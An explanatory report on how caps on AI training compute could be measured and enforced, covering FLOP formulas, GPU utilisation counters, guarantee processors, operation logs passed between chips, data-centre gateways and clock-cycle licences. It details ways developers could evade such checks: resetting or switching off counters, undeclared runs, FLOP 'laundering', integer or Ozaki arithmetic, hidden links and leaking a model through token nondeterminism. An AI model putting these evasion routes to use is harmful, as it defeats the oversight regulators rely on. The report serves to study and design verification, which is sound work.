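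A full proof covers a whole chain of calculations and need not reveal the model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains that matrix multiplication suits these proofs well because the prover's extra work grows only in proportion to the size of the matrices. More of the work can come from the commitment, a cryptographic fingerprint that stops the prover from later changing the model's parameters or intermediate results. AI models have a great many of these numbers, and the prover must use the commitment to the parameters repeatedly. Li and colleagues say that distributed networks prefer random spot checks because of the resources needed to prove complex calculations.

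These proofs do not necessarily measure work. Freivalds' check accepts a correct answer whether the GPU used the schoolbook method or Strassen's, or copied the answer from a file. The verifier can record 137 billion operations for it, but that number is calculated from a formula rather than measured. Other systems, such as RISC Zero and SP1, prove that a program ran correctly on a simulated processor. The steps are then well defined, as they are on Ethereum's virtual machine, but the prover has to account for every one.

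Another problem with using proofs for a cap is that a proof shows that a certain computation took place, whereas a cap requires evidence that no more than a certain amount did. A developer who had used twice the permitted compute could submit valid proofs for half of it and not mention the rest. Ethereum does not have this problem because a transaction can change the network's records only through steps that the nodes themselves have counted, but chips in a data centre can do work that nobody outside knows about.

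### Declaring the operations

The checker has to be close to the chip to catch undeclared work. *Part II* of a three-part report on hardware guarantees (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes a separate "guarantee processor", which is sealed in with the AI chip and checks the chip's work against agreed rules. The developer declares each operation, such as multiplying two blocks of given sizes, and the processor links the declarations into a graph that shows which results fed into which. It can then calculate the number of arithmetic operations from the declared sizes.

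The guarantee processor checks the declarations by recomputing a random part of each result. It can catch a persistent cheat while repeating little of the work. If one declared result in a hundred were false, 500 random checks would catch at least one false result more than 99 per cent of the time.

A developer could declare the whole computation in advance, which would let the processor reject a forbidden job before it started. This works for programs that always perform the same operations, but not for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts, selected as the model runs. More generally, Rice's theorem shows that no procedure can answer every question about what an arbitrary program will do. Petrie and Aarne are unsure how much this matters for AI workloads, and point out that a developer can avoid the difficulty by declaring each operation as it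 happens.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that each chip would produce about 10 kilobytes of declarations per second, or one gigabyte per second for a cluster of 100,000 chips. That is too much for every guarantee processor to keep a full copy for long, so the processors would have to divide the analysis among themselves or keep only summaries. The scheme also requires new hardware or changes to existing parts, and they set 2027 as the target for large-scale deployment.

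Random recomputation shows only that the declared operations are genuine. To enforce a cap, the guarantee processor must also monitor all instructions and data that reach the chip, so that the developer cannot run an undeclared job. Petrie and Aarne therefore favour a design in which all data entering or leaving the chip passes through the guarantee processor.

### Who chooses the counting rule

Given these examples, the claim that abstract compute cannot be attested holds only for compute with no counting rule. A unit does not have to correspond to anything physical. It can be attested once people agree on a rule that turns events into a number and on a counter they all trust. FLOP also needs such a rule, for instance to specify how to treat padding and different numeric formats, so the units that Chandra and colleagues accept differ from abstract compute mainly in how completely they are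 defined.

The rule for counting operations is a policy choice, because it affects how much computation a cap allows. Suppose a developer uses Strassen's method once in every matrix multiplication. If the rule counts the operations that the chip executed, the developer can do about 14 per cent more matrix multiplications under the same cap. If the rule assigns 2 × B × D × F operations to each matrix multiplication, the faster method gives no extra allowance. Regulators might prefer the first rule because a chip can count executed operations directly, or the second because it treats developers alike whichever method they use.

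Changing the rule later also changes the cap, even if the limit stays the same. The Ethereum Foundation's *Glamsterdam Repricing Impact for Smart Contract Developers* (2026) reports that when its teams replayed old transactions under the upcoming gas prices, most were unaffected, but some ran out of gas at their original limits. Raising the limit fixed most of these failures, but a few contracts had fixed amounts, such as 2,300 gas, written into their code and could still fail.

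A legal limit of 10^24 FLOP could change in the same way. If a technical body could revise the counting rule, it could tighten or loosen the limit without amending the law. If the law fixed the rule permanently, the rule might not cover the instructions of future chips. Either way, a signed count would have to identify the version of the rule used, as AccTEE does by including the weights in the attested software.

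## Counting operations on one chip

An engineer can calculate a FLOP figure from the size of the model and the amount of text, or read it from counters on the chip. The calculation gives model FLOP, the operations that the model's mathematics requires, while the counters give hardware FLOP, the operations that the chip executed. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) defines both terms and notes that model FLOP depend only on the model, not on the chip or software.

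### Calculating model FLOP

The formula 2 × B × D × F gives the number of operations in one matrix multiplication. Adding these up over every matrix in a model is tedious, so engineers use a shortcut that needs only the number of parameters, N.

For a model with N parameters, inference takes about 2N FLOP per token, or two operations per parameter. Training takes about 6N. *CWM* (2025), a report on a model that writes code, explains that the other 4N come from working backwards through each matrix after the forward calculation, once to find how the error depends on the matrix's parameters and once to find how it depends on the matrix's input. Each of these steps takes about as much arithmetic as the forward calculation.

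Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations. For 8 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, that is 9.6 × 10^22 FLOP. The draft treaty that bans runs above 10^24 FLOP would also require approval for this smaller run.

The 6N shortcut goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), which deliberately left out some of the arithmetic. The largest omission is attention, the step that relates tokens to one another. The arithmetic it requires per token grows with the context, which is the length of text the model handles at once. In a standard model that represents each token as a row of 8,192 numbers, attention adds about 2 per cent to the 6N when the context is 2,048 tokens long. With a context of 512,000 tokens, it would add more than five times the 6N.

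The models in the 2020 paper mostly had contexts of 1,024 tokens, so the omission hardly mattered. Contexts are now much longer. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a late training stage with a context of 512,000 tokens. Beam's software relates each token only to others in the same document, so the number of operations depends on document length, which the 6ND rule leaves out.

In a mixture-of-experts model, N includes only the active parameters, meaning those that a given token passes through. Training a model with 200 billion parameters, 10 billion of them active, takes about 6 × 10^10 FLOP per token. Using the full 200 billion would give a figure 20 times too high. Beam's developers count six operations per active parameter per token and leave out attention.

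An outsider may know neither a model's number of parameters nor the number of tokens it was trained on. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* describes how to estimate compute from the hardware and the training time instead. *Estimation*, a page of Epoch's documentation, applies this method to ImageGPT, a 2020 model whose developers reported using roughly 2,500 chip-days on V100s. A V100 performs at most 125 trillion FLOP/s in a 16-bit format. Epoch assumed that the chips achieved 30 per cent of this and estimated the training compute at 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

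The numeric format and the fraction of peak speed were both guesses. The developers had not stated the format, and large training runs typically reach 30 to 50 per cent of peak speed. At 50 per cent, the same run would come to 1.35 × 10^22 FLOP, which is above the draft treaty's approval threshold of 10^22, while the lower estimate is below it.

### Why chips execute more

Chips usually execute more operations than the model requires, partly because they do some of the work twice. The backward calculation needs intermediate results from the forward calculation, and storing all of them takes a lot of memory. Many developers therefore discard them and recalculate them when needed, a technique called activation recomputation. Repeating the whole forward calculation raises hardware FLOP by a third, from 6N to 8N per token, without changing model FLOP.

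A developer can also recalculate only some of the intermediate results. *Reducing Activation Recomputation* proposes discarding those that take up a lot of memory but take few operations to recalculate. For GPT-3, a model from 2020, this would save 70 per cent of the memory for intermediate results and add only 2.7 per cent to the operations. So the difference between model FLOP and hardware FLOP depends partly on how much memory the developer has.

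Another reason is padding. Chips multiply large matrices in blocks of fixed size, called tiles. If the tiles are 128 rows high, a matrix with 130 rows needs two of them, and the chip fills the unused rows with zeros and computes all 256. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, measured the extra work on two of Nvidia's own chips, the H100 and the newer GB200:

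| Square matrices | Extra operations from padding |
|---|---|
| 4,096 rows or more, in multiples of 128 | 2 to 3 per cent on average, up to about 9 per cent |
| 4,096 rows or more, any size | About 5 per cent on average, up to about 12 per cent |
| Fewer than 512 rows | Can exceed 50 per cent |

Padding matters more for small models, because large models mostly use large matrices. *Pagoda* (Prashanthi, Sahoo and colleagues, 2025) compares calculated operation counts for five fairly small models with a GPU's counters. Four of the calculations were within 15 per cent of the counters. The fifth, for the image model MobileNet, gave 29 billion operations, while the counters showed 46 billion. Many of MobileNet's layers do not fill the tiles. When Prashanthi and colleagues resized one such layer to fit, its calculated and measured counts differed by less than 6 per cent.

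Even a measured count can require conversion into FLOP, because one matrix instruction performs thousands of additions and multiplications. Prashanthi and colleagues multiplied their reading by 2,048, a factor that depends on the chip's design.

### Overall FLOP Utilization

Nvidia has tried to measure operations without knowing anything about the model. When its engineers reviewed the efficiency of several of the company's GPU clusters, only about a fifth of the jobs reported how much of the chips' peak speed they achieved. Pedersen and colleagues therefore developed a metric called Overall FLOP Utilization (OFU), which needs just two readings from each chip:

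OFU = share of clock cycles in which the matrix units are active × actual clock speed ÷ maximum clock speed

The matrix units, which Nvidia calls Tensor Cores, are circuits that only multiply matrices. In an H100, they perform 16 times as many operations per cycle as the general-purpose circuits. The second factor is needed because a chip reaches its advertised speed only at its maximum clock speed, and it often slows down to limit heat and power.

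Suppose an H100's matrix units are active in 60 per cent of cycles and its clock runs at 80 per cent of the maximum. OFU is then 48 per cent. Multiplying this by the chip's peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s and by the time gives the number of operations, which is about 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP for one hour.

The calculation should divide by the maximum clock speed of the matrix units, which is 1,830 megahertz on the H100. The H100's other processors run at up to 1,980 megahertz, and dividing by that figure would make the count about 8 per cent too low. Nvidia has not published a separate maximum for the GB200's matrix units, so Pedersen and colleagues used the chip's general maximum, which reproduces the advertised peak performance.

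The activity reading is an average over up to 30 seconds, whereas the clock reading shows only the speed at that moment. During one long multiplication, an H100's clock varied between about 1,200 and 1,560 megahertz. These variations largely cancel out over many readings. With one reading every 30 seconds for 50 minutes, the error was under a quarter of a percentage point. Neither reading is a running total, so to get the total for a training run, somebody has to collect readings at least every 30 seconds throughout, and any gap leaves work uncounted.

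Pedersen and colleagues first tested OFU on 3,500 single matrix multiplications, in random sizes and several numeric formats. They knew exactly how many operations each one required. OFU was usually one or two percentage points too high, mainly because the counters include padding. After they corrected for padding, the error was at most two points in 95 to 100 per cent of the multiplications, depending on the chip and format. The correction required a separate measurement of each multiplication, which would be impractical for an unknown job.

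An error of two percentage points can still matter for a cap. Average utilisation in the clusters Nvidia reviewed was about 20 per cent of peak, so an error of that size would be a tenth of the operations.

The second test used 608 real training jobs, run on between 8 and 5,888 H100s. For each job, Pedersen and colleagues compared OFU with the utilisation that the training software had calculated from the model's design. The correlation was only 0.53, but it rose to 0.78 after they removed 82 jobs for which the software had used a wrong formula. The 0.78 figure therefore covers 526 jobs, although the paper's abstract gives it as the result for all 608.

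One of the removed jobs trained a mixture-of-experts model on 288 GPUs. The software reported a utilisation of 54.27 per cent, which made the job look like one of the most efficient in the company, while the counters showed 25.58 per cent. The model shortens each token's row from 2,048 numbers to 512 before sending it to the experts, but the software's formula assumed the full 2,048. The corrected formula gave 18.45 per cent, so the counters still showed 39 per cent more operations than the calculation. Pedersen and colleagues do not explain this remaining difference. Padding and recomputation would both raise the number of operations counted.

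In another case, the software's figure was too low. Calculated utilisation for a video-generation model was 26 per cent, while its OFU was 34 per cent. The formula had left out recomputation, and including it raised the calculated figure to 33 per cent.

Both errors arose because the formulas did not account for new kinds of model, not because anyone was trying to deceive Nvidia. A cap based on those formulas would have stopped the first job far too early and let the second run too long. The counters revealed both errors because they do not depend on a description of the model.

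### Numeric formats and uncounted work

The activity reading shows how long the matrix units worked but not which numeric format they used. A format with fewer bits lets the chip do more operations in the same time. Uchino, Ozaki and Imamura (2026), in *Double-Precision Matrix Multiplication Emulation via Ozaki-II Scheme with FP8 Quantization*, list the peak rates of recent Nvidia chips, in trillions of operations per second:

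| Format | B200 | B300 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP4 (4-bit floating point) | 9,000 | 14,000 | 35,000 |
| FP8 | 4,500 | 4,500 | 17,500 |
| FP16 | 2,250 | 2,250 | 4,000 |
| FP32 | 75 | 75 | 130 |
| FP64 | 37 | 1.2 | 33 |
| INT8 (8-bit whole numbers) | 4,500 | 150 | 250 |

A B200 with an OFU of 50 per cent may be doing 1,125 trillion operations per second in FP16 or 4,500 trillion in FP4, so a regulator has to know the number format to convert OFU into FLOP.

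Many jobs use several formats. Pedersen and colleagues describe a month of training on 6,144 GPUs that mixed 4-bit, 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic. They calculated an effective peak for such jobs, weighting each format's peak by its share of the work. If a B200 does three-quarters of its operations in FP8 and one-quarter in FP16, its effective peak is 3,600 trillion FLOP/s.

The shares came from the training software, so the supposedly independent measurement relied on the developer's own figures. That was acceptable within Nvidia, and the calculated utilisation and OFU differed by less than one percentage point on average. Under a cap, the developer in the B200 example could claim to have used only FP16. The regulator would then use a peak of 2,250 trillion operations per second instead of 3,600 trillion, and would undercount the operations by 37.5 per cent.

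Chips could count operations in each number format separately. Nvidia's profiling software already reads such counters, and Pedersen and colleagues used them to measure padding. But an operation may not run on the circuits for the format the programmer chose. For example, Nvidia's software sometimes performs multiplications in TF32, a format for matrix units, largely on FP16 circuits.

OFU also leaves out operations on the general-purpose circuits. In normal AI work this makes little difference, because matrix multiplication accounts for 99.8 per cent of the operations in a typical layer of a language model. A developer could try to avoid the meter by multiplying matrices on the general-purpose circuits. At the peak rates in the table, a B200 would take 30 times as long in FP32 on those circuits as in FP16 on its matrix units, so few developers would find this worthwhile.

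Integer arithmetic offers a better way around a FLOP meter. Integer operations are not floating-point operations, and Pedersen and colleagues say their activity counter covers only floating-point instructions. A B200 multiplies 8-bit integers as fast as 8-bit floating-point numbers, and AI models can run on either. Whether a legal limit in FLOP covers integer work depends on how the law defines an operation.

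### The Ozaki scheme

A chip can also use integer arithmetic to produce floating-point results. Scientific programs often need FP64, a 64-bit format much more precise than AI requires, but chipmakers have put most of their effort into small formats. The Ozaki scheme computes a high-precision matrix product from many low-precision ones. Uchino and colleagues work with its second version, which relies on remainders.

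We can calculate 12 × 15 by multiplying remainders no larger than 6. Dividing 12 by 7, 9 and 11 leaves remainders of 5, 3 and 1. Dividing 15 by the same numbers leaves 1, 6 and 4. Multiplying the matching remainders gives 5, 18 and 4, and dividing these products by 7, 9 and 11 respectively leaves 5, 0 and 4. The only whole number below 693 (7 × 9 × 11) that leaves these three remainders is 180, which is the correct answer.

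The Ozaki scheme does this with whole matrices. The program scales the numbers up and drops the remaining fractions to get large whole numbers, then divides each one by at least 14 divisors, none greater than 256. The remainders fit into 8 bits, so the chip's integer units can multiply them. The program then combines the products into one matrix and scales it back.

FP8 is less suited to the job, because it can represent whole numbers without gaps only up to 16. Uchino and colleagues found a way to split each remainder into two smaller parts. Their method needs 12 divisors and three multiplications for each, or 36 in total. For two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the main work is as follows:

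| Method | Matrix products | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Directly in FP64 | 1 | 137 billion in FP64 |
| Ozaki scheme with integers | At least 14 | 1.9 trillion in INT8 |
| Ozaki scheme with FP8 | At least 36 | 4.9 trillion in FP8 |

All three methods give about the same result, but a meter for floating-point operations would record 137 billion operations for the first, almost none for the second, and 36 times as many for the third as for the first.

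Speed is a good reason to use the scheme. In tests, the integer method was up to 24 times as fast as ordinary FP64 on an RTX 5080, a chip for gaming computers, and up to 3.9 times as fast on a B200. For Rubin, Nvidia advertises 200 trillion FP64 operations per second with emulation, compared with 33 trillion without it. *DGEMM with Ozaki Scheme I/II on FP4 Tensor Cores* (2026) extends the approach to 4-bit units.

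AI developers have less use for the scheme, since they already train in small formats. But it shows that integer units can do precise floating-point work, which a FLOP cap would miss if it ignored integer operations. How much the cap could miss depends on the chip. The B300's integer units are a thirtieth as fast as its FP8 units, while Uchino and colleagues report that Google's TPU v6e has an advertised integer rate twice its FP8 rate. A regulator could count integer operations too, but would then have to decide how many of them equal one FLOP.

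### Counters and unwilling operators

An operator under a cap may have a reason to falsify the counter readings, unlike programmers who tune their own code. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) points out that users can control and reset the counters. Pedersen and colleagues also collected their readings through ordinary monitoring software, which a cluster's owner runs and could switch off to hide a training run. The counters are also off in confidential mode.

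Accurate readings would not settle every dispute either. Suppose a developer declares a training run of 6 × 10^23 FLOP, calculated with the 6ND rule, and the counters show 8 × 10^23. Full recomputation would explain the difference exactly, but so would a second, undeclared run a third as large as the first. An inspector would have to examine the training code or job records to tell which had happened.

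Counters are therefore most useful where operators broadly cooperate. They can expose a wrong formula, as they did at Nvidia, and they make lying harder, because a dishonest developer has to falsify two figures consistently. Ansari compares three designs for a meter on the chip and rates reusing existing counters as the cheapest and the weakest against an adversary. He suggests it for near-term domestic regulation, with stronger designs for cases that need more assurance. He cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop full on-chip mechanisms, and another four years to deploy them widely enough.

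A stronger meter would have to keep its total through a loss of power, which is difficult for a number that rises by trillions every second. Flash memory keeps its contents without power, but writing to it is slow and gradually wears it out. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* suggests keeping the count in fast memory and copying it to flash about once an hour. A capacitor would store enough charge to save the latest value if somebody cut the power.

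*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists two sources for a chip's FLOP log besides the existing counters: the code the chip executes, which a separate processor could scan, and the chip's power use. Scanning the code could also show which numeric format each instruction uses. Power use gives a rougher estimate. In *flop around and find out llm training workload size*, a test on two V100s, estimates from power and other outside signals had a median error of 10.4 per cent, which rose to about 25 per cent when the operator tried to mislead the estimator.

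## Adding up operations across chips and assigning them to a model

A legal threshold applies to a single model, but each hardware counter records only the operations of the chip it belongs to. Training a large model takes thousands of chips, which exchange results throughout the run and may do other jobs before and after it. To calculate the model's total, someone has to decide which chips contributed and which of their operations to count.

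Auditors can do part of this accounting with ordinary business records. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes audits that use a cloud company's billing records, usage metrics and chip allocations to work out how many FLOP each customer received. But a customer may train several models, or rent chips from several companies at once, so the audits would probably work only if the companies shared information about their customers.

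If a developer owns its data centre, there are no cloud company's records to check its reports against. It could report that 80 per cent of its chips answer users' questions and 20 per cent train models when all of them are working on one training run, or it could report one long run as several unrelated ones. Petrie and Aarne give both examples in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, and propose a method in which the operation count travels with the data from chip to chip.

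### A log that travels with the data

Petrie and Aarne count every operation that could have influenced a result. For a result on one chip, this means the chip's own operations and those of every chip whose data reached it, directly or through others. The guarantee processor, through which all of the chip's data passes, keeps the count. The procedure has five steps:

1. The operator switches each chip off, for long enough that its memory loses its contents, and then on again.
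2. The guarantee processor opens a new session with its own identification number and sets the session's count to zero. It raises this count as the chip works.
3. Whenever the chip sends data to another chip, the guarantee processor first sends its entire log, which lists every session it knows of and the count for each.
4. The receiving guarantee processor adds any sessions that are new to it. For a session already in its log, it keeps the higher of the two counts.
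5. When a result leaves the cluster, the guarantee processor can attach a signed certificate containing the log. The sum of the counts is the total for that result.

The certificate does not have to reveal all this to a regulator. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes how guarantee processors could combine detailed records into a single signed statement that a model took less than a certain number of FLOP. The regulator would not learn the exact figure or how the developer had divided up the work.

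An operator can cheat an ordinary usage counter by resetting the chip, but here the reset also destroys the results of the operations counted. Any chip that has already received those results keeps the old session's count in its log. The operator could save the results elsewhere before the reset, but could then reload them only with their certificate or as outside data, which is subject to special rules.

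### Double counting

It would be simpler to send one running total with the data. Petrie and Aarne show why this fails with an example in which chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back:

| Event | Single running total | Log, one count per session |
|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 operations | A has 2,000 | A's log: A 2,000 |
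| B receives A's result and performs 1,000 | B has 3,000 | B's log: A 2,000, B 1,000 |
| A receives B's result | A has 2,000 + 3,000 = 5,000 | A's log: A 2,000, B 1,000 |

Together, the two chips performed 3,000 operations, but the running total is 5,000 because it counts A's first 2,000 twice. A can use the log to identify 2,000 of the operations behind B's result as its own.

The error would grow quickly in a real training run, where chips exchange results at every step. Suppose two chips swap results ten times, each performing 1,000 operations before every swap. Together they perform 20,000 operations, but if each chip added the other's total to its own at every swap, both would end with a total of about two million.

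Keeping the higher count works because a session's count can only rise. If one log gives 2,000 for chip A and another gives 2,500, the 2,500 is more recent and already includes the 2,000.

The log is fairly small. Each session needs 16 bytes for its ID and 12 bytes for its count, enough for totals up to about 8 × 10^28. Petrie and Aarne estimate roughly 30 megabytes for a million sources, which they consider insignificant because accelerators typically send one another gigabytes of data. The log's size would matter more for short messages, since a full log would be 30 times as large as a one-megabyte message. They suggest that some chips could summarise the counts for a whole group.

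In a long transfer, the log goes first, but the chip may keep calculating while the data is being sent, and these later operations could affect the data sent last. The guarantee processor therefore reports a slightly higher count than the current one and halts the transfer if the chip exceeds the reported count. It also holds back incoming data until the transfer has finished. The added margin doesn't build up from chip to chip, because each receiver keeps the highest count instead of adding the counts.

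### Which operations count towards a model

With one exception, the log gives an upper limit on the operations used to produce a result, because it includes everything a chip has done in the current session, including work unrelated to the model. If a chip is used to answer users' questions for a week and then joins a training run without a restart, the week's operations count towards the new model.

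The exception is work that affects a model without producing a message. Petrie and Aarne mention failed attempts to generate reasoning examples for training a model. Suppose a developer uses 100 chips to attempt a hard problem, one attempt succeeds, and the developer trains a model on that solution. The other 99 chips send nothing, so their operations are not logged, even though the developer needed many attempts to get the solution.

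Because the log stays with a model's parameters, it can prevent several ways of evading a training threshold. Ansari lists some, including fine-tuning a finished model, enlarging a model after its first training, and transferring a large model's abilities to another model. In each case the new model's count would include the old one's, provided that the old model's parameters or answers came with their log.

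Inheritance can also give a small training run a very large total. Suppose a hospital uses 10^18 FLOP to train a small model on answers from a chatbot whose own training took 9 × 10^23 FLOP. The hospital's run is far below the 10^22 FLOP at which the draft treaty requires approval, but its logged total would be slightly more than 9 × 10^23. The method cannot give the chatbot's operations less weight when the hospital uses only a few answers.

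Using a finished model raises a similar problem, because each answer adds operations to the log. A rule that stopped all work at 10^24 FLOP would eventually stop this chatbot from answering. A cluster of 1,000 H100s at peak speed could perform the remaining 10^23 operations in 28 hours. The rule would have to apply only to training, so the guarantee processor would have to detect training. Petrie and Aarne list this as a harder check to develop after basic FLOP counting.

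A certificate for one model also does not show whether the developer has secretly trained a larger one. To rule this out, Petrie and colleagues propose "compute accounting", in which the developer collects signed records of all the work its chips have done and shows that they add up to the data centre's total capacity. The guarantee processors would also confirm when chips were idle. Because training runs fall well short of peak speed, the operations alone would never add up to full capacity, so the accounts would also have to cover the chips' time.

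### Data from outside

Training data and users' messages come from outside the cluster and have no log. A developer could exploit this by saving a half-trained model, removing its certificate and reloading it as if it were ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne call this FLOP "laundering" and propose two rules against it.

Under the first rule, the guarantee processor records the data's hash and size, and an auditor must sign a statement that the data with this hash came from people and not from another computation. The auditor may have checked random samples and their sources before signing. This would be difficult for modern training sets, which often include text that AI models wrote.

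The second rule imposes a delay. The guarantee processor accepts the data only if an auditor saw its hash, or a public blockchain recorded it, at least a set time earlier. Suppose the limit is 10^26 FLOP and the delay is three months. A developer aiming for 10^27 would have to split the work into ten runs and wait before reloading the model each time. Petrie and Aarne put the total at 30 months or more, and the nine waits between runs alone would take 27. The delay slows cheating but doesn't prevent it, because the operation count restarts from zero each time the model is reloaded.

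A much shorter delay, of a few seconds, might be enough to stop two clusters from secretly working on the same model at the same time if they train it in the ordinary way, because their chips need one another's results so often that the delay would slow them badly. It would probably make little difference to training methods that communicate much less. Ansari reports that start-ups have already used such methods to train models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

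Both rules would also affect people who have nothing to hide. A company that wanted to train a model on its own records could publish a hash without revealing them, but it would have to finalise the data three months in advance. A forecasting or news model could not learn from anything more recent. With an audit, the company could use new data at once, but somebody would have to look at samples of it.

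A chatbot cannot work with a three-month delay or an audit of every message, so Petrie and Aarne would let small amounts of unexplained data in freely and record the total. They do not say how much to allow, and a popular service would soon use up a small allowance. If a million users each sent five kilobytes of text a day, the service would receive five gigabytes daily. In just over three days, that would add up to the size of a model with 8 billion parameters at two bytes each. Even a short delay could be a nuisance for an AI agent, since three seconds for each of 100 tool calls adds five minutes to a task.

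### What the method assumes

Petrie and Aarne assume that the guarantee processor has an accurate count of its own chip's operations. Random errors in these counts would largely cancel out over thousands of chips, but a consistent error would carry through to the model's total. If every chip counted 20 per cent too few operations, the total would also be 20 per cent too low.

The method also requires every connection to pass through a guarantee processor. Otherwise, an operator could add a hidden cable or wireless link between two clusters and move data without it being logged. The guarantee processors could help prevent this by encrypting data so that only devices they had approved could read it. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all traffic on an H100's fast links to neighbouring chips, at 900 gigabytes per second, would take about 3 per cent of the chip's computing power, or equivalent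 extra hardware. Network switches that do calculations on passing data would need guarantee processors too.

If an attacker took over one guarantee processor, the rule of keeping the highest count would prevent them from lowering a count that other chips had already logged. The attacker could still leave out the compromised chip's own operations.

Even a perfect log covers only what runs on the monitored chips. A developer could train several models separately, each below the limit, and combine them outside the cluster into a larger system that sends each question to the most suitable one. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that the chips could not easily detect this. They suggest that regulators look for large numbers of similar training runs, and they expect the combined system to perform worse than a single large model. They also think that fine-tuning or merging models on unmonitored chips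 would gain a developer at most about a factor of ten in compute. Regulators could allow for this by setting lower limits for models that leave the monitored system.

### Prototypes and alternatives

The guarantee processor is still mainly a design. *flex HEGs memo* (2024) had already proposed a secure processor that would check a job's maximum FLOP count. Petrie and Aarne mention one prototype, but it measures power and is not on the data path. Ansari cites an assessment that found no working prototypes of on-chip metering, and notes that nobody has published an estimate of how much a chip would slow down if all its traffic went through a guarantee processor. No test published by late 2026 appears to have run the log method on real accelerators.

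Petrie and Aarne outline a development programme that would cost $10 million to $100 million. Their estimates for its main parts add up to roughly 40 to 90 person-years. They expect deployment to take two to four years if the parts fit easily into existing machines, and longer if chipmakers have to redesign their products.

Rival governments would also have to trust the same processor. Cankaya points out in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* that arms control researchers have tried and failed for three decades to build electronics that both sides of a nuclear treaty could trust. A manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon. This change leaves the layout intact and is nearly impossible to detect, even with an electron microscope.

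*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) therefore proposes a design that needs no such processor. A gateway hashes all data entering or leaving a data centre. The developer keeps the data, and an inspector can later ask for any part of it. A separate, secure cluster then repeats the declared work and checks that it produces the same output. Optical splitters send each side a copy of the signals, so both can check the gateway without trusting the other's equipment. As with the guarantee processor's spot checks, a few thousand random samples would probably expose even rare false records.

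The gateway does not count operations, so an inspector would have to calculate them from the work the developer declared. The developer could still run a secret job inside the data centre. The gateway is supposed to make it infeasible to get the results out, but Cankaya and colleagues found that a developer could hide about 0.1 bits of information in each token. This is possible because AI chips don't always produce exactly the same output twice, so the inspector has to tolerate small differences. A cluster of 200,000 GPUs, each writing 2,000 tokens per second, could leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. Software that makes the output exactly repeatable would prevent most of this leakage.

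Cankaya and colleagues have simulated parts of the gateway in software but have not yet tested it in hardware. The gateway also depends on a sealed building, as the log method depends on sealed chips. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* warns that a state could smuggle data around the monitored cables, for instance with hardware hidden inside servers where a trained inspector would not find it. According to Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, Amodo's progress tracker shows good progress on algorithms that check work by repeating it. But the tracker lists physical security, the security of the checking servers and the reliable installation of network monitors as "not on track", and nobody has yet begun systematic attempts to defeat the checks.

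## Running time, clock cycles and compute licences

Every chip already has a clock, so time is easier to measure than operations. A rule about hours also needs no convention for padding or number formats. But it doesn't limit how many operations the chips perform per hour, and the choice of clock affects whom a regulator has to trust.

### Hours, chip-hours and cycles

Wall-clock time is the time between the start and end of a job. It doesn't include the number of chips, so a 24-hour limit is the same for a job on one chip as for a job on 10,000. Chip-hours multiply the hours by the number of chips, so 1,000 chips running for a day use 24,000 chip-hours. A count of clock cycles covers a single chip. An H100 whose matrix units run at their maximum of 1,830 megahertz completes about 6.6 trillion cycles an hour.

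| Unit | Who or what can record it | What the record leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Wall-clock time | A clock that the verifier trusts | The number of chips |
| Chip-hours | A cloud company's billing system | Chips that the company doesn't own |
| Clock cycles | The chip itself | The date, and any time spent switched off |

Cloud companies already record chip-hours because they charge for them. Ansari rates these records as currently deployable, the highest of his four levels of readiness. He cites a proposal for cloud companies to add up each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at chosen fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. But companies also charge for hours when a customer holds a chip without using it.

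A chip needs a real-time clock, which keeps the date and time, to measure how long it was switched off. Such a clock is difficult to protect from the chip's owner. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* warns that an attacker could slow it or speed it up by changing the temperature or interfering with the power supply. The paper suggests correcting the clock continuously for such changes, and deleting the chip's private keys if the sensors detect something abnormal. The *flex HEGs memo* lists a clock protected by tamper detection and mentions cryptographically verified timestamps. An operator can delay a signed timestamp, so the chip would also have to limit how long it waits for one.

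Counting clock cycles requires no outside time source, but cycles do not convert into hours at a fixed rate. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) reports measurements of a GPU on a platform that did not allow a fixed clock speed. The GPU's own control system varied the speed between 1,335 and 1,410 megahertz. At those speeds, 10^15 cycles would take between 8.2 and 8.7 days.

### Petrie's offline licence

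Offline licensing disables an AI chip unless the chip has an unused licence, which it can check without a network connection. The think tank CNAS (2024) compares such licences to the keys that unlock paid software and says some commercial hardware already uses them. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a minimal design that a manufacturer could add to existing chips through a firmware update. Petrie mainly wanted to make stolen and smuggled chips useless.

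The licence is a small file containing the number of clock cycles it allows, the ID of the chip it is for and an ID of its own. The regulator signs the file with a private key. Petrie's example allows 10^15 cycles. The chip uses it as follows:

1. When the chip starts, it first checks that its firmware is genuine. It then looks in its permanent memory for a licence.
2. It checks that the licence names this chip, that the allowance is reasonable (not negative, for example) and that the signature matches the regulator's public key. The licence's ID must also be higher than that of any licence the chip has already used.
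3. If no licence passes, the chip reports an error and refuses to compute.
4. If one passes, the chip records its ID as used and adds the allowance to a meter. The owner can then use the chip normally.
5. The meter falls as clock cycles pass. At zero the chip halts and looks for another licence.

An owner with several stored licences would hardly notice the change from one to the next, but the chip would stop working once none were left.

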